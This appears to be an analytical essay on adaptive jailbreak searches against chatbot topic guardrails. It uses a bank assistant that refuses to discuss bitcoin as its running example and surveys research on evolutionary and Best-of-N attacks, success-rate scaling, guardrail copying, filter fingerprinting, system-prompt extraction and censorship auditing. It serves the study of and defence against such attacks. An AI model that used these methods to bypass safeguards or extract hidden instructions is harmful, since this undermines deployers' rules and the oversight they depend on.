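A program can get the bank's assistant to explain how to buy bitcoin even if nobody has told it that the bank forbids the subject. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The guardrail has gaps, so the assistant answers some requests that the bank means to forbid.
2. Some content-preserving rewrites of the bitcoin question fall into those gaps.
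3. The success signal shows the searcher which attempts came closer to a bypass.
4. Queries are cheap enough for the searcher to send as many as it needs.

If all four premises are true, the searcher can keep varying the question and building on the closest attempts until it gets an explanation. The bank's rule affects which attempts fail, but the searcher only has to see that they failed. But none of the premises is true of every chatbot, and there is a serious objection to each.

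### A search with 20 framings

Suppose a tester has 20 framings of "How do I buy bitcoin?", where a framing is a particular combination of wording, role and setting. One framing gets an explanation 30% of the time, two get one 5% of the time, and the other 17 never work. The tester doesn't know which is which, so they pick one at random for each query. The chance that a query succeeds is

(0.30 + 0.05 + 0.05)/20 = 0.02

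and the chance of at least one success in 50 queries is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

When a framing works, the tester can use it again. It is probably the best of the 20, because the best framing contributes 0.30 of the 0.40 in the first sum and so produces 75% of first successes. The expected success rate of the next query is therefore

0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.24

This is 12 times the original rate. Another 50 queries would produce about 12 explanations on average instead of one.

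The first success might have been luck with one of the weaker framings. If that framing then fails ten times in a row, the chance that it is the best one drops from 75% to about 12%, and the tester should go back to trying others.

The tester doesn't use the bank's rule at any step. They need a question, a list of framings and the ability to recognise an explanation of how to buy bitcoin. The procedure would be the same if the bank had banned all talk of investments or allowed only talk of banking, although different framings might work.

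The example assumes that three of the framings work, that their success rates don't change during the search, and that nobody blocks the tester's account. If none of the 20 framings worked, no number of queries would help.

### The loop

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps: propose, score, select and update. In the example, the tester proposes a framing, scores it by checking for an explanation, selects the first framing that works and updates the plan to reuse that framing. Most kinds of search follow this loop but carry out the steps differently.

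| Kind of search | Propose | Score | Select | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Make a random variation of the request | Check whether it worked | Stop at the first success | Nothing |
| Evolutionary or tree search | Have a language model rewrite earlier attempts | Have a judge rate the answer | Keep the best attempts | Change the pool of attempts to build on |
| Reinforcement learning | Have an attacking model write an attempt | Calculate a reward from the answer | Favour attempts with high rewards | Change the attacking model's parameters |
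| Human trial and error | Write or edit a prompt | Read the answer | Keep what looks promising | Form a new idea of what might work |

Repeated sampling is barely adaptive, because the earlier answers affect only when the program stops. It learns nothing from a failed attempt.

Evolutionary search makes new attempts by changing earlier ones. In Nasr and colleagues' version, a language model received a selection of past attempts, with their scores and the answers they produced, and wrote eight new ones. The program sorted attempts by length and by how much they differed from the others, and kept the best in each category so that the pool didn't fill up with copies of one idea. A simpler version with a single pool did slightly worse in a few settings, but the researchers doubt that the exact algorithm matters much.

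Tree search develops several lines of attempts at once and drops the weakest. In their test of political refusals, Liu and colleagues kept up to eight lines for up to eight steps, which allowed at most 64 attempts per request.

Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model itself. Nasr and colleagues gave the model five attempts per session and showed it the answer and a score after each attempt. They ran 32 sessions for every test case and used the scores to adjust the model's parameters so it would produce more attempts like the successful ones.

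People do much the same when they edit a prompt, read the answer and try again. They can also abandon a line of attempts and start from an idea that no small edit would have produced.

### Gaps in 12 defences

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had typically tested with fixed lists of known attacks or with general-purpose searches not adapted to the defence.

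Some defences added instructions to the prompt or trained the model on examples of attacks, while others used a separate filter or a hidden check.

The researchers tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office and travel tasks while reading material that contains an attacker's hidden instruction. The table compares AgentDojo's fixed attack with their evolutionary search on two models. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts of the prompt, while PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters.

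| Defence | Model | Fixed attack succeeded (%) | Search succeeded (%) | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 100 | 13 |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0 | 75 | 58 |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 99 | 14 |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 0 | 47 | 73.5 |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 71 | 46 |
| PIGuard | GPT-5 Mini | 0 | 49 | 82 |
| Model Armor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 90 | 22 |
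| Model Armor | GPT-5 Mini | 0 | 56 | 76 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so anyone testing with only that attack would have found no gaps in the model. The medians leave out cases where the search found nothing in 800 queries, so they understate the effort a searcher should expect.

The researchers also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both the search and the participants attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants together succeeded in all 29.

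This comparison favours the participants, because it counts a success if any of them succeeded, whereas the search had only one run. Only three people tried all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and its results varied a lot between runs, so several short searches might do better than one long one.

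None of the 12 defences enforced a topic rule like the bank's, but the narrow guardrails in *OffTopicEval* had gaps too, even with the best models.

The main objection is that developers can rule out some failures by design. Nasr and colleagues left out "plan-then-execute" systems, in which an agent decides what to do before it reads any outside text. A hidden instruction in that text comes too late to change the plan, so most of the researchers' attacks would have been certain to fail, but this design suits only some tasks.

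The bank could get a similar guarantee from an assistant that only picks from a list of answers written by the bank's staff. If none of the answers explains bitcoin, no wording can make the assistant explain it. But the assistant also couldn't help with any banking question the staff hadn't anticipated. The premise that there are gaps therefore applies to chatbots that write their own answers, and even for those it is based on experience rather than proof.

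### Random rewrites

A search can find a bypass by making random changes to a request. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tried up to 10,000 versions of each of 159 harmful requests, making random changes such as scrambling letters and switching capitals while keeping the requests readable. At least one version worked for 89% of the requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they gave Claude each original request once, 0.6% succeeded.

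The number of attempts explains part of this increase, but changing the text also helped. With 500 attempts per request, changing the text succeeded 3.5 times as often on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 22 times as often on GPT-4o, as repeating it unchanged. The researchers read every answer that their judge flagged, so these successes aren't just judge errors, but they did count incomplete answers that contained relevant information.

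A version that has worked once may still fail on most attempts, like the framings in the bank example. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful version again, it worked only about 20% of the time.

One objection is that a rewrite can get past the guardrail but make the answer worse. *The Jailbreak Tax*, a 2025 paper, calls this loss the jailbreak tax and defines it as the share of a model's normal performance that is lost when someone bypasses its guardrail. For example, a model may make more mistakes when it has to decode a cipher or keep up an elaborate role.

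More capable models seem to lose less performance when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on several Claude models. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance, while the more capable Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost only 7.7%. Even a large loss of performance would do little to protect the bank, because wrong answers break its rule too.

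### Learning from failed attempts

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, is the best test of whether feedback helps. Each of its 21 scenarios has a narrow rule for an AI agent. For example, a human resources assistant must not reveal a confidential salary band, and a conference assistant must not accept a paper whose review scores are too low. A program checks the agent's output for violations in each scenario.

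Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both attacker and defender, in 945 contests. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and was given its earlier attempts, the defender's answers and feedback from the check. The defender started afresh each time. The table shows how often each defender had failed after a given number of rounds.

| Rounds | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
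|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 13.0 |
| 15 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 16.8 |

The abstract by Jain and colleagues on the conference's website gives somewhat higher final rates, from 8.3% to 19.0%. In both versions, a test that stopped after the first attempt would have missed nearly all the failures.

More attempts would lead to more successes even if the attacker learned nothing from them. To isolate the effect of learning, the researchers ran three of the scenarios both with and without letting the attacker see its earlier attempts and the answers, allowing 15 attempts in both cases. Attackers with this history won 13 of 36 contests, while those without it won none.

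That is a large difference for such a small experiment. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender had approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but 11 to 0 is still convincing. What the attackers learned is less clear. An attacker without a history can't tell what it has already tried, so it may keep sending similar messages. Some of the benefit could therefore come from avoiding repetition rather than from recognising which attempts came closer.

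Successful attempts were also fairly specific to the model they had bypassed. When Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences of messages, they worked again on the same model in 67% of trials but on a different model in 12%. Sequences from contests against GPT-5.4 were an exception, working on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials. A searcher will generally do better with feedback from the chatbot it wants to bypass than with a list of messages that worked elsewhere.

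The attackers never succeeded in six of the 21 scenarios. A broader check, which looked for forbidden text anywhere in the output, found violations in three of these, although some violations of this kind only repeated text that the attacker had supplied. In another of the six, the agent must not order more than 10,000 of any item. All three defenders followed this rule, but gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model, broke it in 88% of contests against itself. Neither test found violations in the last two scenarios, which could mean that there was no gap or that the attackers didn't find it.

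The search relies on feedback that the deployer partly controls. A filter that always returns the same refusal reveals very little, as described in the previous section. A deployer can also send misleading feedback. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) describes a defence that replies to suspected attacks with harmless text that looks like a successful jailbreak, so the attacker's judge records a success and the search stops.

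A content check or a human reader would detect this trick. It would also work badly for the bank, because a convincing fake guide to buying bitcoin would appear to break the bank's own rule, and an honest customer might receive it by mistake.

The defence can also change during the search. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes a defence that keeps learning as attempts come in. During one such search, answers from models with this defence stayed close to refusals, while answers under a fixed defence gradually moved away from them.

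Remembering the conversation can also help the defender. In another experiment by Jain and colleagues, attackers succeeded in 57.4% of contests when the defender started afresh each round and in 31.5% when it remembered the earlier rounds. But 12 of the 14 contests behind that difference came from one scenario, in which the agent lists tasks from a meeting transcript. Memory may therefore help only with some rules, and a customer can usually erase it by opening a new chat.

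Lei and colleagues' two-turn test suggested that memory can also help the attacker. Although a record of failed attempts may make a model more cautious, a record of successful ones may make it more willing to continue.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

A searcher needs to know how many queries to expect, and so does a deployer who wants to make searching too expensive. Hughes and colleagues found that most of their successes came early. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 versions per request were enough for a 41% success rate, compared with 78% for 10,000. The relationship roughly followed a power law,

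−log(*S*) = *aN*⁻ᵇ

where *S* is the attack success rate, *N* is the number of attempts per request, and *a* and *b* depend on the model. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, the researchers could predict the success rate at 10,000 to within about 4 percentage points on average for text requests.

This slow growth in success is surprising. If each attempt at a request has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance that all *N* fail is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which shrinks exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that this chance, averaged over many requests, can still follow a power law if enough of them are very hard. Easy requests succeed early, so further attempts mostly go into the hard ones. The table shows a simple case with two requests, whose chances of success per attempt are 10% and 0.1%.

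| Attempts | Easier request succeeds | Harder request succeeds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 10% | 55% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63% | 82% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this idea into a forecast. They assume that the chances of success for different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large *N*, the success rate is then approximately

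*S*(*N*) = 1 − *CN*⁻ᵅ

where *C* is a constant and a small α means that many requests are very hard. If *S*(*n*) is the rate measured after *n* attempts, the forecast becomes

*S*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *S*(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)ᵅ

For example, if 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the formula predicts 84% within 1,000. In the researchers' tests, such forecasts were wrong by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

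They also found that the attack that works better on the first attempt doesn't always work better later. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse than a more sophisticated attack at first but had overtaken it by the 15th attempt. A deployer who compares attacks by their first attempts could therefore prepare for the wrong one.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the curve is a true power law. In this model, the chance that a variation works is

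*p* = min(1, e^(−*A* − *h*/*T*))

where *A* is a fixed barrier for the request, *h* is a second barrier that differs randomly between variations, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. The model implies that the exponent slowly increases with the number of attempts, so a forecast with a fixed exponent will eventually predict too few successes. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were indeed too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

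Biroli fitted the model to results from up to 100 attempts and used it to predict results at 10,000. The tests used five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the tests added random noise to the language model's internal representation of the request, which a customer on a website can't do. The exponent could plausibly drift in deployed chatbots too, but these experiments don't establish by how much.

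### The price of a query

A modest search is cheap. Running Hughes and colleagues' attack on GPT-4o with 100 attempts per request cost $9 and succeeded for half of the requests. A search that proposes better prompts needs fewer attempts. Combining the attack's random changes with another known attack cut the attempts needed for a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274.

A deployer can hinder a search by charging for queries, limiting their number or banning accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter. These measures are a serious obstacle when a search needs hundreds of thousands of messages, as AISI's did, but less so when it needs about 100, which a person could send in under two hours at one a minute.

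A high price also works only if the search costs more than the answer is worth to the searcher. In November 2024, an online game called Freysa charged players for each message to an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency prize. Players had to persuade the agent to hand over the prize, and the price of a message rose as the game went on. The software developer Willison wrote in *0xfreysa/agent* that 195 people sent 482 messages, and that the price had reached $444.36 by the time someone won. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reported that the winner got the agent to misinterpret the function that released the money.

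Each message cost $444 and the prize was about $45,000, so another attempt was worth paying for if it had more than about a 1% chance of success. Few customers would pay to hear about bitcoin from a bank's assistant, since they can read about it elsewhere for free. Even a small charge or a daily limit might deter them from trying, though it would also annoy customers with ordinary questions.

Freysa is a good example of human search under a rising price, but not of search without knowledge of the rule, because players could read the game's system prompt and source code.

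### What the searcher already knows

A searcher that hasn't been told the rule can still usually recognise the reply it is looking for. It may also learn part of the rule from a refusal, for example if the bank's assistant says that it can't discuss cryptocurrency.

In many experiments, the attackers had extra information. Nasr and colleagues gave their reinforcement-learning attackers the method section of the paper describing each defence. Jain and colleagues told their attackers the objective of each scenario. These results are good evidence that adaptive search works, but weaker evidence that it works without information about the defence. *AlcaTRAz* distinguishes between attackers who are unaware of a defence, those who know only that one exists, and those who know its rule.

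Other results come closer to a search without inside knowledge. The random changes in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* used no information about the model or its guardrail. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, the participants didn't know whether a defence was in place. The researchers' own evolutionary search got past one of the hidden checks 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 without explicit knowledge of how the check worked.

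A search that isn't told the rule still relies on known tactics. Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search tried different languages, encodings, document formats and disguises without specific guidance from a person, but the researchers noticed no completely new strategy. The attacking model had presumably learned about many of these tactics from its training text. The search found which ones worked on a particular target and how to adapt them.

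Different attackers bring different knowledge. In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 won 53 of its 315 contests as attacker, Gemini 2.5 Pro won 38 and GPT-5.4 won 17. Together, the three models found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful messages against each defender as the best attacker did alone, although they had three times as many contests. Models sometimes refuse to write attacks, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks the knowledge to attack.

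The general ability of the models also affects whether a search succeeds. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) reports tests of more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers, but success depended on the gap in capability between attacker and target. Attackers did well when they were at least as capable as their target and much worse when the target was more capable. A bank that uses a small model for its assistant to save money may therefore make a bypass easier to find, because customers can use a much stronger model to write their attempts.

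## Whether keeping the rule secret helps

A searcher can get past the bank's topic rule without knowing it, but knowing the rule might make the search easier. The bank could therefore hide its system prompt and give the same vague refusal to every forbidden question. How much this would help depends on what the searcher needs to know.

### Three kinds of knowledge

Suppose a customer tries many versions of "How do I buy bitcoin?" until one gets an explanation. The customer now knows one input that works, but hasn't seen the sentence in the system prompt that forbids cryptocurrency and may not be able to predict whether the assistant would refuse a question about shares.

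These are three separate kinds of knowledge. As before, *F* is the set of requests the bank means to forbid, and *R* is the set its assistant refuses. An input that works is a single request in *F* but outside *R*. A model that predicts refusals approximates *R*. The text of the rule describes *F*, perhaps badly.

Someone can have one kind of knowledge without the others. The employee who wrote the bank's rule knows every word of it but may not know that a misspelling gets past it. A prediction model can also be accurate without helping anyone find a bypass. If the assistant refuses 95 of 100 versions of the bitcoin question, a model that always predicts a refusal is right 95% of the time but misses all five bypasses.

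A prediction model is more useful if it shares some of the assistant's mistakes, because a searcher can then try thousands of versions on it privately and send the bank only the most promising ones. This uses fewer queries and triggers the bank's filter less often.

Refusals can also reveal much of a rule to someone who has never seen its text. The table shows how an assistant would respond if it perfectly followed each of three possible rules.

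| Question | Rule: no cryptocurrency | Rule: no investments | Rule: only accounts, cards and payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I buy bitcoin? | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| How do I buy shares? | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |
| Can you write me a poem? | Answers | Answers | Refuses |

After the first refusal, a customer can tell these rules apart with two more ordinary questions. The bank can't prevent this by making its refusals vague, because the customer only needs to see which questions get answers. A more reliable guardrail reveals more about the rule, because its refusals match it more closely. The customer still wouldn't know the rule's exact wording, but a searcher rarely needs it.

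### A search with and without inside knowledge

The closest comparison of informed and uninformed search involves MELON, one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked. MELON protects AI agents from prompt injection by running each agent twice. In the first run, the agent carries out the user's request, and MELON records its actions, such as sending an email. In the second, MELON replaces that request with a harmless one to summarise the material the agent has read. If the agent repeats any of its earlier actions, the material probably contains an instruction, so MELON raises an alarm. The design relies on the attacker not knowing about the second request.

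An evolutionary search got past MELON, a hidden check, 76% of the time without explicit knowledge of how it worked. With full knowledge of MELON's paper and code, the search succeeded 95% of the time. The uninformed search found some attacks by chance that affected only the first of MELON's two runs, while the informed search quickly began to target them.

Secrecy therefore seems to have stopped about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, since (95 − 76)/95 = 0.20. That is a benefit, but a defence that fails three times out of four is still poor. The two success rates also don't show how much longer the uninformed search took, and secrecy may help most by slowing the search.

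This result is hard to apply to the bank because MELON guards against prompt injection, not forbidden topics. The missing information was also different, since the attackers knew which action they wanted the agent to take but not how the defence would detect it. The bank's equivalent secret would be that its filter examines one message at a time, and knowing that could help a searcher more than knowing the sentence "Do not discuss cryptocurrency". The comparison supports hiding how a guardrail works more than hiding what it forbids.

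### Finding the forbidden topics

Researchers have developed ways to find out from the outside what a model refuses to discuss. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) built a program that writes the opening of the model's answer so that the model continues with a list of sensitive subjects. The program uses those subjects to find others, much as a web crawler follows links, and separately checks whether the model refuses requests about each subject.

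The first test of the crawler used Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose developers published its safety training data. That data covers 36 kinds of request, including fraud and misinformation but also incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as a person. Within 1,000 prompts, the crawler found 83% of these kinds. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 77% with fewer prompts.

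In the paper's breakdown by category, the crawler got 30 of the 36 topics and simple asking got 28, although the abstract lists 31 for the crawler. The elaborate method was hardly worth the extra effort for this model.

The crawler was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a model that refuses many political questions about China. The researchers didn't find the political topics by asking the model what it wouldn't discuss, but the crawler found them. A model's own account of its limits may therefore leave out the ones that outsiders most want to know about.

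The crawler needs a developer interface that lets someone write the start of an answer. When the paper appeared, Anthropic offered this for Claude, but OpenAI, Google and xAI did not offer it. A customer on the bank's website couldn't do this either, but could still ask what the assistant won't discuss.

Rager and colleagues also point out that the crawler can't distinguish a deliberate limit from an accidental result of training. If it reported that the bank's assistant refuses to discuss blockchains, a reader might wrongly conclude that the bank had banned the subject.

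### Copying a guardrail

A list of topics still doesn't predict how a chatbot will respond to a particular message. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) tried to predict these responses by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to imitate the protective behaviour of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. The imitated chatbot scored the small model's answers, and training concentrated on prompts where the two behaved most differently. The researchers reported a rule-matching rate above 0.92 for less than $85 in fees.

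The 92% rate comes from multiple-choice questions about values, covering nine philosophical and ethical dimensions. It doesn't measure the share of rules recovered. Models from different developers may agree on many such questions anyway, so a high rate is weak evidence that the copy learned one chatbot's particular rules, and no evidence that anyone recovered the text of those rules.

The copies were also more permissive than the originals. On a set of jailbreak prompts, an automated judge gave ChatGPT's answers a toxicity score of 0.025 and the copy's answers 0.201, where lower is safer. The scores were 0.114 and 0.277 for DeepSeek, and 0.054 and 0.294 for Qwen3. A searcher who practised on such a copy would find many prompts that get past the copy but that the real chatbot would block.

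The copies correctly separated malicious prompts from harmless ones 84% to 90% of the time. But accuracy on typical prompts doesn't show whether a copy has the same gaps as the original, which is what matters to a searcher. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compared six methods for copying language models and found that no single measure captures how well a copy matches its original, and that larger query budgets didn't always produce better copies.

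### Identifying the filter

A searcher doesn't need to copy a filter that is already public. Many deployers use open guard models, which are language models trained to classify messages as safe or unsafe and released for anyone to download. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced AP-Test, a method for finding out whether a chatbot uses a particular guard model.

AP-Test uses prompts that one guard model wrongly flags as unsafe and others let through. If a chatbot refuses these prompts about as often as the guard model flags them, it probably uses that model. The researchers tried to identify four guard models, WildGuard and three versions of LlamaGuard, in chatbots based on Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. They tested 11 versions of each chatbot, one without a filter and ten with different filters. AP-Test made no mistakes, whether the filter checked the user's messages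 or the chatbot's answers. It also made none on 36 chatbots covering every combination of six input and six output settings, including no filter.

Someone who knows which open filter a chatbot uses can download it and read its scores, or even calculate gradients. The search then has no plateau, and most of it can run without sending the deployer anything.

AP-Test can only check for guard models whose parameters the tester has. Yang and colleagues didn't test rule-based filters, and they describe identifying a fully proprietary filter as a harder problem. The four guard models detect general harms such as violence, so without modification they wouldn't enforce the bank's rule. But if the bank adapted one of them to detect cryptocurrency, AP-Test might identify it, because the test for LlamaGuard also detected two filters that another developer had built from LlamaGuard.

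### Getting the text from the system prompt

The most direct way to learn the rule's text is to get the chatbot to reveal its system prompt. *Just Ask* (January 2026) reports extracting the system prompts of all 41 models tested.

Results varied more in a much larger test from November. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, put a random 16-character code in the system prompt of 363 models, along with an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, partly steered by a person, tried to obtain the code. It succeeded at least once with 296 of the 346 models it could be tested on (86%) and failed with the other 50. The remaining 17 models were unavailable or unsuitable.

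Many of the newest models kept the code secret, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. This is good evidence that models can become better at protecting a secret, but it doesn't prove that these models always will, because they were tested only against the methods the agent tried. The choice of model also matters for a deployer trying to save money, because GPT-5 kept the code secret but the smaller GPT-5 nano did not.

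Nobody can guess a random 16-character code, so a correct one proves that the secret leaked. But if the bank's assistant produces a plausible topic rule about cryptocurrency, it may have made up the wording, and an outsider would find it hard to tell.

Deployers can also watch for attempts to extract the prompt. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that looks for suspicious messages and for patterns across a series of related ones. Against two automated attacks that adapted to the chatbot's replies, the detector reduced exact leaks to 0–1% and partial leaks to 1–9%. In tests that mixed attacks with ordinary requests, it wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of the ordinary ones.

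The detector follows one session at a time, so it doesn't cover attackers who spread their questions over several accounts. More importantly for the bank, it looks for attempts to extract the prompt. A customer who keeps rewording a question about bitcoin isn't doing that, and could find a bypass even if the detector worked perfectly.

### What the bank should keep secret

The best argument for secrecy is that it makes an attacker's work harder. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) describes leaked instructions as reconnaissance, because they can reveal what a system can do and what defenses it has. In an example from *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a bank's chatbot has hidden instructions about internal connections, access rights and account actions. Leaking these would be much more serious than leaking the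 sentence about cryptocurrency.

This is a reason to keep such details out of the system prompt. Serpa and colleagues note that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes security guidance for software developers, advises that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret". The bank can still tell customers that its assistant doesn't discuss cryptocurrency without publishing the rest of the prompt.

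Secrecy may also stop casual users. Someone who gets a vague refusal may give up, while someone who learns what the bank has banned may treat it as a challenge. This is plausible, but the MELON experiment did not test it, because its attacker was a program that makes hundreds of attempts. Casual users can also copy an input that someone else has found, and keeping the rule's text secret does not stop them once instructions for misusing a chatbot are circulating, as they were after the Chipotle episode.

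The classic argument against relying on secrecy is Kerckhoffs's principle. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Modern encryption follows this principle by keeping only a short key secret. The key is practically impossible to guess, and its owner can replace it if it leaks.

A topic rule has neither advantage. Customers can work out its subject from a few refusals, and the bank can't replace the rule after a leak because it still wants to forbid discussion of cryptocurrency. The bank can change some details of its guardrail, such as the filter's threshold, so those details are more like a key, although they are much easier to work around. Yao and colleagues suggest altering guardrails over time so that copies of them become outdated.

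Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the bank should not depend on keeping the rule secret, but it doesn't have to publish everything. Nasr and colleagues apply the principle to testing by assuming that the attacker knows the design, so that the result reflects the strength of the defence and not the attacker's ignorance. The bank could give its testers the full system prompt and still withhold it from customers. If the guardrail held up against informed testers, secrecy would be an extra obstacle for everyone else.

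Vague refusals also leave honest customers unsure what to do. A customer who asks why the bank blocked a payment to a cryptocurrency exchange and gets only "I can't help with that" doesn't know whether to rephrase the question or phone the bank. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), older models such as GPT-4o often refused with a fixed sentence, while newer ones more often give reasons. Giving reasons reveals more of the rule, but it also helps the customer know where to go next.

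One compromise is to be open about the refusal but not necessarily about the reason. According to thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's guidance lets Claude keep its reasons for declining to itself, but Claude should make clear that it isn't helping. Under the same policy, the bank's assistant could decline openly but couldn't deflect with a deliberately useless answer.

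Large developers already publish many of their general rules. Anthropic has released *Claude's Constitution* (2026) in full, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains which of the company's published rules deployers and users cannot override. A searcher can learn from these documents what the developers want, but not where the gaps are.

The subject of the bank's rule is therefore hardly worth hiding. It makes more sense to hide the filter's scores, its threshold and any known bypasses, because they would help a searcher directly and are of no use to customers.

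### Auditing undisclosed censorship

Secrecy is harder to defend when a chatbot withholds information of public importance. Customers lose little if the bank's assistant won't discuss bitcoin, but people who rely on a general chatbot for news or history may not notice that it leaves out a subject, and they can't object to a rule they don't know exists. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) defines censorship as refusal with a political or institutional dimension. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) adds that withholding permissible information can prevent people from challenging a defective policy.

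Auditors who want to uncover such rules use many of the same methods as people who want to evade them. They vary requests, look for patterns in the refusals and try to obtain the withheld information. This is a legitimate use, and sometimes even the deployer learns something new from it.

One example is R1-1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the search company Perplexity modified to remove political censorship. Perplexity tested it with a fixed set of questions and found no censorship. Rager and colleagues then ran their crawler on a compressed version, which is cheaper to operate, and found refusals on ten groups of topics. The uncompressed version refused none of them. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service was using the compressed version, and Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025. Publishing the intended rule would not have revealed the problem,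 because Perplexity didn't know its service was breaking the rule.

An audit that looks only for refusals can miss censorship in the form of false answers. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects that Chinese developers censor. The models often gave false answers but occasionally gave correct ones, so they evidently had at least some of the knowledge. The researchers compared ways of getting more truthful answers by checking the answers against a list of more than 1,500 facts.

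Several methods helped, and the strongest also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none eliminated the false answers. The researchers also asked the censored models to judge whether their own answers were false, and the models did this nearly as well as an uncensored one. An auditor may therefore be able to detect a false answer even when no method produces a true one.

Casademunt and colleagues used an uncensored model to compile their list of facts and had a second model check the results. Auditors need an independent source like this because a chatbot's answer can change under pressure without becoming true.

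Publishing these methods lets developers train their models to resist them. Rager and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but think public awareness matters more, particularly since the main techniques were already well known. Auditors can limit the risk of helping people evade legitimate rules by sharing the inputs that got past a rule only with the developer and other auditors. They can still show that a chatbot avoids a subject by publishing the list of topics, the refusal rates and a description of the test.

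## What a claim of robustness means

An audit's published refusal rates show how often a chatbot declines plain requests, but not how many of those refusals would hold if the user kept trying. A bank's assistant might refuse 98 of 100 plainly worded questions about cryptocurrency and still answer most of them after some rewording, so the bank has to measure refusals of plain and reworded questions separately.

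### Strictness and robustness

Strictness is how often a chatbot refuses forbidden requests when users make them plainly. Robustness is how often a refusal survives an adaptive search.

The usual measure, the attack success rate, is the share of forbidden requests for which an attack obtains the content. It combines requests that the chatbot would have answered anyway with requests that it initially refused. The conditional attack success rate is the share of initially refused requests for which an attack later obtains the content within its query budget.

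For *n* forbidden requests, let *Zᵢ* be 1 if the chatbot refuses request *i* when asked plainly and 0 if it doesn't. Let *Aᵢ* be 1 if the attack obtains the content and 0 if it doesn't. Then

attack success rate = Σ*Aᵢ* / *n*

conditional attack success rate = Σ*ZᵢAᵢ* / Σ*Zᵢ*

Suppose a tester sends the same 100 forbidden questions to two assistants and then runs a search on every refusal.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
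|---|---|---|
| Questions refused when asked plainly | 90 | 20 |
| Refusals the search overcame | 45 | 5 |
| Conditional attack success rate | 50% | 25% |
| Attack success rate | 55% | 85% |

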